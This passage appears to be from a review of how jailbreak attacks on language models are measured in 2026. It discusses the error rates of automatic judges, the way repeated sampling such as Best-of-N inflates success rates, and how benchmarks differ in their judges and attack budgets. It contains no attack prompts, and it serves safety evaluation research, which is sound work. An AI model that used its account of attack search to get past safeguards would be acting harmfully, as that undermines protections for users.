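Judges with the same name can also differ in strictness. On a set of 330 labelled replies, *JailMeter* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring rubric, found only 26% of the successful attacks. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six judges on the same replies and ranked StrongREJECT second, with an F1 score of 85%. F1 combines the share of successes found with the share of positive verdicts that are right, so a score of 85% requires finding at least 74% of the successes. Mu ran five of the judges on one shared language model, so the model applying the rubric probably explains much of the difference.

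Using one judge for every attack doesn't fully control the comparison, because the judge's error rates can differ between attacks. Repeated sampling is especially prone to false successes, since every extra reply is another chance for an error. If a judge wrongly accepted 4% of failures at random, 100 failed replies would produce at least one false success 98% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because real errors aren't independent and judges seldom misclassify a flat refusal as compliance.

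In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed. He et al. stop at the first reply that the judge accepts, so some of Best-of-N's gain at 100 calls may be due to judge error.

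The paper's headline claim, that judges do little better than chance, should be treated with more caution. The researchers tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, all of which the first judge had marked as harmful. A judge that made the same errors as the first would also mark them all as harmful and score 50%, even if it were right about most ordinary replies. The study shows that judges do badly on replies that another judge misclassifies, and a long search is likely to find such replies.

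### What is usual in 2026?

Benchmarks now normally use the same judge for all the attacks they compare, but different benchmarks use different judges. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to judge 30 attacks on 10 models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses HarmBench's classifier, which was chosen after a small test of four judges. On one set of replies in that test, the judges' agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.64.

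Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, went further and calibrated a group of judges against human labels, but found that the judges still tended to call safe replies unsafe. Their benchmark is designed mainly to compare models. Across eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack, though three models gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked. Maple and colleagues keep the exact prompts and code private to prevent misuse, so only approved reviewers can check them.

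Equal budgets are less common. Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its default settings, so their ranking reflects both how good an attack is and how much searching it does. According to He and colleagues, most studies report a success rate but often ignore the budget used to reach it. They base this on their reading of the literature rather than a count, so it is hard to say how fast practice is changing.

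Several other papers address the problem. *MT-JailBench* (2026) limits the budgets of multi-turn attacks and separately measures how often they still succeed when three judges must agree. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing either the judge or the number of replies can change which attack looks strongest. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that an attack's best single setting misses many requests that its other settings solve, with a gap of 18 to 33 percentage points. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives slower successes less credit, but the penalty is weak for budgets that differ a hundredfold, because with the chosen weight a success that uses the whole budget still earns at least 0.8 of a point.

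There is little evidence about search methods alone. HarmBench, *Jailbreak Foundry* and *Fair ASR* compare complete attacks that each produce prompts in their own way, as Zeng and colleagues did with the 15 attacks in OpenAttack. A counterpart to Yoo and colleagues' benchmark would give several search methods the same transformation, limits, judge and number of calls, which none of the three does.
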